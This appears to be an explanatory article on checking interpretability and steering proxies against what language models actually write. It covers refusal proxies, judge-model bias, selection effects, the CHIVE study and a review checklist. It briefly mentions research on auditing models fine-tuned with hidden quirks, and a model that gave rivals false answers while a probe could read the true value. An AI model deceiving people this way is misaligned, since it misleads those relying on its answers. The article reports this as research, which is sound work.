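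Numerical precision and software can both affect a model's measured behavior. When Aamir and Bin Adil reran one model at two lower precisions, 10% to 12% of the labels changed. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, but they add noise to a comparison, and a net change in one direction will look like an effect of the intervention. The repetitive loops in Llama-3.1 8B's conversations came mostly from the software that allows interventions, since the standard software produced loops in under 1% of conversations. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore used the same software with and without the intervention, and ran everything at full precision.

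### Repeating it on new prompts

The researcher in the invented example could repair the proxy by adding "Unfortunately" to the list of refusal openings. The proxy would then agree with the text much better on these 200 prompts, but the researcher found the missing word using those same prompts, so they would need to test the repair on new prompts to see whether it works in general.

New wording can also overturn a finding. In an earlier study with one fixed sentence for each kind of objection, Aamir and Bin Adil found that emotional objections were far more damaging than simple ones in Llama-3.2 1B, with an odds ratio of 4.0. With five versions of each sentence, the ratio fell to 0.86, indistinguishable from no difference. They concluded that the original result depended on the particular sentences used.

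The new versions created their own labeling problem. Some no longer included a request to reconsider, and models responded to the framing instead of the question. For example, when the user wrote that the model's friends disagreed, the model might reply that it had no friends. The judge had counted such replies as withdrawn answers. A second round of grading found that these replies made up 50% to 99% of the apparent withdrawals, depending on the model.

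### Reporting noise and disagreements

With 200 prompts, chance can move a result by several points. If steering changes 34 requests from refused to answered and 4 the other way, the refusal rate drops by 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 21. If the proxy changes on 80 requests, all in the same direction, it drops by 40 points, with an interval of about 33 to 47. The intervals are far apart, so sampling noise doesn't explain why the proxy and the text disagree.

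These intervals assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. If the researcher instead checks the results as they come in and stops when the effect looks convincing, the intervals are too narrow. Asiaee gives a simple bound for the error in an average of scores between 0 and 1. For one rate measured on 200 prompts, the bound is 9.6 percentage points if the researcher checks the results once and 19.2 if they can stop at any time. Asiaee also describes a more efficient method that adapts to how much the scores vary. For circuits in GPT-2 small, it reduced the margin from about 0.070 to 0.005 after 2,000 tests.

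An analysis can also find a pattern where none exists. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparently meaningful activity in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar test on an untrained version of BERT with random weights, where a probe could still predict the sentiment of movie reviews better than chance. Running the whole analysis on a randomized network, or with random directions matched in strength as Raj did, shows how large a result the method produces by itself. Twenty random controls are enough for a basic test, because if the real vector beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

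A paper should give the disagreements between proxy and behavior as much space as the agreement rate. A reader who knows that 40 of the 52 missed refusals began with "Unfortunately" can predict when the proxy will fail again.

### Why choosing by the proxy weakens it

Researchers often use the same proxy to choose a layer or direction and to report how well that choice works. *SteeringSafety* (2025), for example, tries many layers and, for some methods, strengths from −3 to 3, and keeps the setting that performs best on a validation set. A search like this is often necessary, but the best score among many candidates is partly due to luck.

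Aamir and Bin Adil measured how much luck can contribute to a head's score. They looked for attention heads whose activations predicted whether a model would switch to a wrong answer, then shuffled the labels 200 times and recorded the best head's score each time. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best of 784 heads had an AUROC of at least 0.821 in 5% of the shuffles. With the real labels, the best head scored 0.840, which only narrowly beats what a search this large can find in noise. Without the shuffles, that score would have looked like strong evidence.

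The usual remedy is to choose a proxy on one set of data and report its score on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses its probe's layer from 32 candidates using only training data, so the choice can't inflate the test scores. Sadeghi and Becker chose and scored probe directions on the same data, then tested the effect of separating the two steps. With the steps separated, the AUROC at the layer they had used stayed within 0.006 of the best layer's. Their probes for truthfulness and sentiment were already highly accurate and differed little between the later layers, so selection could inflate the scores only slightly. Separation matters much more in a search through hundreds of noisy candidates.

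Testing on new data can rule out a chance result, but the proxy may still differ from the behavior. Suppose that steering at layer 12 lowers both the proxy and written refusals by 20 points, while steering at layer 18 lowers the proxy by 40 points and written refusals by 15. A researcher who chooses by the proxy picks layer 18, even though steering at layer 12 reduces refusals more. On new prompts, the proxy may fall by 40 points again because the vector at layer 18 reliably suppresses the word "I". The more candidates the researcher tries, the more likely one will move the proxy for reasons unrelated to the behavior.

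Researchers can still use a proxy to narrow a search, for example from 100 settings to five, and then choose among the five based on what the model writes. Whether the shortlist contains a good setting depends on the model and the task, as Bourrel and colleagues found with speech models.

### What papers offer in support of causal claims

Even a proxy that tracks behavior perfectly may not support a claim about the mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers making causal claims should state their identification assumptions, meaning the conditions under which the measurements would establish the claim. For activation patching, they list three:

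- The circuit includes every pathway that matters.
- The patch doesn't activate a pathway that the model wasn't using.
- The metric reflects the behavior that the claim is about.

The six-step procedure tests only the assumption about the metric. The assumption about unused pathways can fail even when the behavior really changes. In Makelov and colleagues' experiments, for example, a patch changed the answer through a dormant pathway.

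Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods. Five used a validation metric, such as faithfulness, in place of stated assumptions, and three did so partly. The other two, both about how such methods fail, clearly separated the metric from the assumptions. None had a section dedicated to its assumptions, although six discussed some of them.

In a second sample of 30 papers, two coders again found no dedicated section. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers used a metric in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

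The audit is too limited to show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and a single coder assessed them. For the 30, the coders had only abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract can't show whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so finding none in the 30 adds very little to finding none in the ten. The coders also agreed only moderately on whether a paper had substituted a metric (kappa 0.43). The audit also shows signs of carelessness. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads for the indirect object task, but the circuit has 26, and they fault that paper for not addressing a concern that other researchers raised a year later.

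Lin and Liu's central point, which doesn't depend on the counts, is that a faithfulness score doesn't by itself show how the model normally does a task. They therefore ask authors to state the other assumptions their conclusion needs, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were wrong.

### CHIVE: scoring tools by measured behavior

Researchers can also test an interpretability tool by checking whether it helps someone predict what a model will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues did this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) with CHIVE, a system developed at Anthropic and its fellowship program. CHIVE finds unexpected behavior in a model's answers, edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs.

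In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The function adds `min` after choosing the random number, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, for instance giving it as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names `max` and `min` had apparently caused the error.

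Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that an edit would change a behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. With 30 answers per prompt, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. A 50-point change is therefore very unlikely to be noise, but a few claims labeled false may involve a real change of about 30 points.

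A second model, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools that read the target model's activations. An activation oracle gives written answers to questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features with their labels. The table shows each predictor's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

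| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more requests or showing more of the activations made no difference.

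The predictor did use what the tools returned. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually toward predicting that the edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, which the predictor could already see in the conversation. They explicitly said that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

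One failure shows how a plausible description can mislead. Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a channel, so Gemma filled in "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behavior. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor favored the right answer when given only the conversation, but switched to a wrong one when also given the descriptions.

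All three tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden quirk and asked an auditor to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves unusual content in the activations that doesn't appear in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an ordinary mistake, however, is usually in the prompt itself.

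CHIVE's evaluation is itself a proxy, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and observe the effect, but people need interpretability tools most when they can't do that. The predictor wasn't allowed to steer or patch the model, because that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict, so the results don't apply to those methods. Nobody knows the best possible score, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

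Anthropic uses similar tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models, for example to argue that a model believed it had permission for something it did. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently without that belief. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive. They also note that most of the case studies in these reports don't show how much a reader could have learned from the conversation alone.

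Karvonen and colleagues also used the same data to train two models to predict how edits would change their own behavior. Both improved substantially, to about the level of Opus reading the same conversations. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the changes just as well, so there was no sign that the two models were using information about themselves that other models lack.

### The case against behavior as the final standard

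Checking a proxy against behavior assumes that the behavioral labels are right. When a judge model supplies them, its errors can distort an effect even if they are the same in every condition. Let $\theta$ be the true refusal rate, $q_1$ the share of refusals that the judge recognizes, and $q_0$ the share of other answers that it correctly labels as not refusals. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the rate the judge will report:

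$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates the problem with a judge that has $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. In the invented example, this judge would report a drop from 60% to 51% when refusals really fell from 50% to 35%, so the 15-point effect would look like 9 points. If researchers have people label some of the answers, they can estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ and solve for the true rate:

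$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

But the judge may label steered text less accurately. If $q_0$ fell to 0.5 after steering, the measured refusal rate would rise from 60% to 64%, and a correction based only on the unsteered answers would still wrongly show an increase. Fiedler found this kind of reversal when comparing two models on biology questions. With the same judge, the denominator $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. People therefore need to label answers from both the steered and the unsteered model.

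A second objection is that behavioral thresholds can hide gradual change. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a small model to follow chains of relations between entities, and counted a chain length as learned when accuracy on new questions passed 95%. In one version of the task, the model needed 13,055 passes through the training data to learn chains of three relations, then only 8 more to learn chains of four. During the first 13,055 passes, it never answered more than 3 of 40 four-relation questions correctly. The threshold makes the four-relation ability look sudden, though the earlier training may have prepared the model for it. Lam-Muir cautions that the model's behavior can't show whether it did.

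The activations contained some information that the model's answers didn't express. On questions the model hadn't yet answered correctly, a probe chose the right answer from 40 possibilities 5.6% of the time, only slightly more than the 4.8% expected from knowing which answers are common. The evidence was stronger in a version of the task that used symbols instead of sentences, where the probe was right 10.2% of the time, compared with an expected 4.6%. Neither result shows that the model used the information. Jayabahu's model is a clearer case of unexpressed information, because it gave rivals false answers while a probe could still read the true value perfectly.

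Two models can also behave identically for different reasons. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could be responding to the profession or to the gender, and no test on similar texts can distinguish the two. Only a model that relies on the profession is making a biased assumption. Lee and colleagues want interpretability to detect such flaws, but they also want its claims to be falsifiable and to predict what happens on new inputs. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor, so they can still check the claim against behavior if they know which behavior to look for.

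Using experts' explanations as the standard instead of behavior has problems too. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to work out what the parts of known circuits do, and scored its answers against published explanations. Some disagreements between the two raised doubts about the published explanations. Earlier researchers had labeled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 samples of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label came from the indirect object task and might still be right there, but it describes the head's general behavior poorly.

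These objections are reasons to measure behavior more carefully and to collect other evidence too, but they don't make an unchecked proxy more trustworthy. If a probe finds something that the model's answers don't show, the researcher still has to explain how it would change the model's behavior and under what conditions.

### A checklist for judging a paper

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, recommend realistic tests and comparisons with standard methods such as prompting. They also defend exploratory work that doesn't yet meet this standard, so these questions are for papers that present a conclusion:

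1. Is the main claim about a score, about what the model writes, or about the mechanism behind it?
2. Did the researchers collect full answers with the intervention applied, at the strength they report?
3. Do they compare the proxy with those answers prompt by prompt, or only compare averages?
4. If a judge model labeled the answers, did people check it on both the changed and the unchanged model?
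5. Did the researchers choose the layer, direction and strength on separate prompts, and did they confirm the choice with something other than the proxy?
6. Does the result hold for new prompts and new wording?
7. Is the effect larger than that of random controls of similar strength, and does the method do better than prompting or simply reading the conversation?
8. Does the paper give intervals, describe the disagreements and say which outputs it dropped?
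9. If the claim is about a mechanism, what assumptions does it need, and what result would have counted against it?
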